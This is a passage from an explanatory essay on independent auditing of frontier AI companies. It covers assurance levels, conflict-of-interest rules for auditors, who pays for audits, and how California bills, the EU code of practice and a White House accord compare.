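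Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, because "audited" can otherwise mean very different things. The first is about the best that outside assessors achieve today, and it relies heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet possible, partly because an auditor cannot easily prove that nobody has hidden a model or switched off a safeguard.

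### Who pays, and who owns shares

The proposal contains several rules to keep auditors honest, most of them borrowed from accounting.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on the result | An auditor who earns more for a clean report |
| A public register of conflicts of interest | Hidden financial or personal ties |
| A waiting period between working for a company and auditing it, and the reverse | An auditor who judges former colleagues or hopes for a job |
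| Limits on other services to the same client | An auditor who checks his own firm's advice |
| Limits on income from one client | An auditor who cannot afford to lose the client |

The first rule leaves a large gap, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants the company to rehire him next year. This was the main weakness of the old arrangement in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the gap and list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in risky fields.

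Insurers look promising as payers because they lose money if an auditor misses a danger. But an insurer cares only about the losses its policy covers, and some insurers are already trying to exclude harm from AI. Even in a catastrophe, an insurer would lose no more than its policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payer because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

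The limit on income from one client is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for five leading AI companies, with equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. To stay below 15%, it would need at least seven equal clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or may have to find clients elsewhere. A higher limit would be easier to meet but would permit the dependence the rule is meant to prevent.

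Share ownership is an even harder problem. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best have worked for the companies and own part of them. Excluding them all might leave the profession with too few qualified people, but auditors who kept their shares could lose money by reporting a serious fault. Many of these companies are private, so a former employee may have no quick way to sell.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company, but other team members may if they disclose them. A recent employee of the company could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor from elsewhere. They recognise that the lead auditor could then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, which has improved audits in accounting. Indirect ownership,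 such as through a pension fund that tracks the stock market, still needs detailed rules.

The compromise relies on disclosure, which may work worst when an expert can't avoid the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure made advisers more honest when they could refuse the conflict, but more biased when they could not. An expert who can't sell his shares can avoid the conflict only by turning down the audit. If these laboratory results apply to auditors, a company's former employees should probably explain its systems to the auditors but take no part in the conclusions, much as a conflicted IRB member may answer questions but not vote.

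AI evaluators have already adopted a standard that covers part of this. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and Brundage's institute AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. It also covers who did the evaluation, what they examined, the limits on their access, and any restrictions on what they could publish.

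With those facts, a reader could tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. The standard would have made little difference to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, because METR had already described its terms in detail. It would matter more when companies do not name their evaluators, which Brundage and colleagues note sometimes happens. But AEF-1 is a voluntary standard written by evaluators, so it depends on their willingness to turn down clients who want secrecy.

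Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and remove those who did poor work. It could also give a second auditor the same access and see whether the two reach the same conclusions, similar to the re-checks used in Gujarat. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board seats, and several governments could appoint members.

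### What laws and agreements require

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The law does not require an outside audit. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Because each company decides what to promise, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, the fine could discourage firm commitments.

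Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage the model caused. Certification would be voluntary, and developers could presumably choose the most lenient approved body, as some drug companies might with IRBs. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss this bill, but they warn that a broad shield from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits would make nearly everyone worse off.

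AB 1405, a bill introduced the same year by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of AI auditors, who would have to enrol before carrying out an audit required by state law. The public could report misconduct by auditors. The bill would not itself require any company to hire one.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, with stricter ones for models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU's code of practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate the models under the stricter duties, including after release, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. By January 2026, most leading developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

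The signatory chooses its own evaluator, who examines what the model can do and how dangerous it is. The exception for companies that cannot find one is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it also gives a company that does not want an evaluation a reason not to search hard. Schuett notes that the Act contains no rule on internal audit, although European banks must have it.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House that the government called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These closely match the three gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it,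 though President Trump called it "morally binding". In October he named the intelligence official Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The next table compares the five. The entries marked "presumably" are inferences.

| | Applies to | Who picks the checker | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers | No outside checker required | Not applicable |
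| California, SB 813 (as introduced) | Developers that want a certificate | Presumably the developer, from an approved list | Whether the developer meets the certifier's standards |
| California, AB 1405 (as introduced) | Auditors | Leaves this to other laws | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | The company | The model's abilities and risks |
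| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Presumably the company | Presumably the company's controls |

None of the five gives an outside checker the job of asking whether a company should build a model at all. A European evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, and the company must then address the danger, but the evaluator need not consider whether anyone would benefit from the model. Auditors under the accord would probably have even less reason to raise the question, because a company can have excellent controls over a project it should not have started.

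A fixed limit on risk would bring auditors closer to judging whether a project should go ahead. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. An auditor could then conclude that a project exceeds the limit however carefully the company runs it. Such a limit would resemble the absolute limit on harm that Beauchamp and DeGrazia propose for animal experiments. Staying below the limit would not show that a project was worthwhile.

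At present, an auditor would seldom have a checkable risk limit to apply. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Rules this vague are of little use to an auditor who may only check whether a company followed them.

### Secrecy, scarce expertise and delay

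Companies can object that auditors would learn their most valuable secrets. The same evaluator may also work for a rival, which is one reason Anthropic does not show METR the design of its models. Some safety information is also dangerous in itself, such as details of how a model might help someone make a weapon.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, who would read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Directors would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to remove, an arbitrator would decide.

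This reply is convincing about trade secrets, because other professions have handled them for decades. It is weaker at the highest levels of assurance, where an auditor has to rule out deception. The auditor then needs access to almost everything, because something might be hidden anywhere. Brundage and colleagues list this conflict between access and confidentiality among the unsolved technical problems.

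Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of leading AI systems. At the time, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If every leading developer asked for the most thorough audits at once, there would be too few experts to carry them out. A law that required such audits too early would encourage quick, poor ones.

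Brundage and colleagues propose raising the requirements as the number of auditors grows. Accounting firms and specialist laboratories could work together under one lead auditor, and university researchers could train and earn money as auditors. Recruiting researchers who had never worked for an AI company would also ease the problem of auditors owning shares in such companies. Auditors might still refuse the riskiest clients for fear that a company would sue them over a bad report, so the proposal would protect those who act in good faith and follow professional standards.

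The shortage also limits how strict the independence rules can be, because every waiting period and ban on owning shares shrinks the pool of eligible people. A regulator could apply the strictest rules to the few people who write the conclusions and looser rules to those who run the tests, which is roughly what the proposal does.

Companies also worry about delay. OpenAI spent six months checking GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the company's methods, and that repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that waiting can be in a company's own interest. Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

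That example supports careful checking in general but not necessarily safety audits. Bard's mistakes were visible and embarrassing, and investors reacted immediately. A company that releases a model with a small chance of causing a disaster may gain market share for years before anything happens, if it ever does. Commercial self-interest is therefore least reliable as a motive to check for the rare, severe risks that these auditors are supposed to examine.

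To reduce delay, Brundage and colleagues propose matching the type of review to how quickly things change. Auditors could examine a company's management and safety culture at fixed intervals, check major releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for smaller changes. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when they changed. A company would not have to wait for a complete audit before every update, though a major release could still take longer.

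The remaining delay matters most if competitors escape it. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always impose some burden, and that companies that volunteer may lose ground to those that do not. Anthropic makes the same argument against pausing alone. A rule for all leading developers in one country would remove this disadvantage among them, but not against developers abroad. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.
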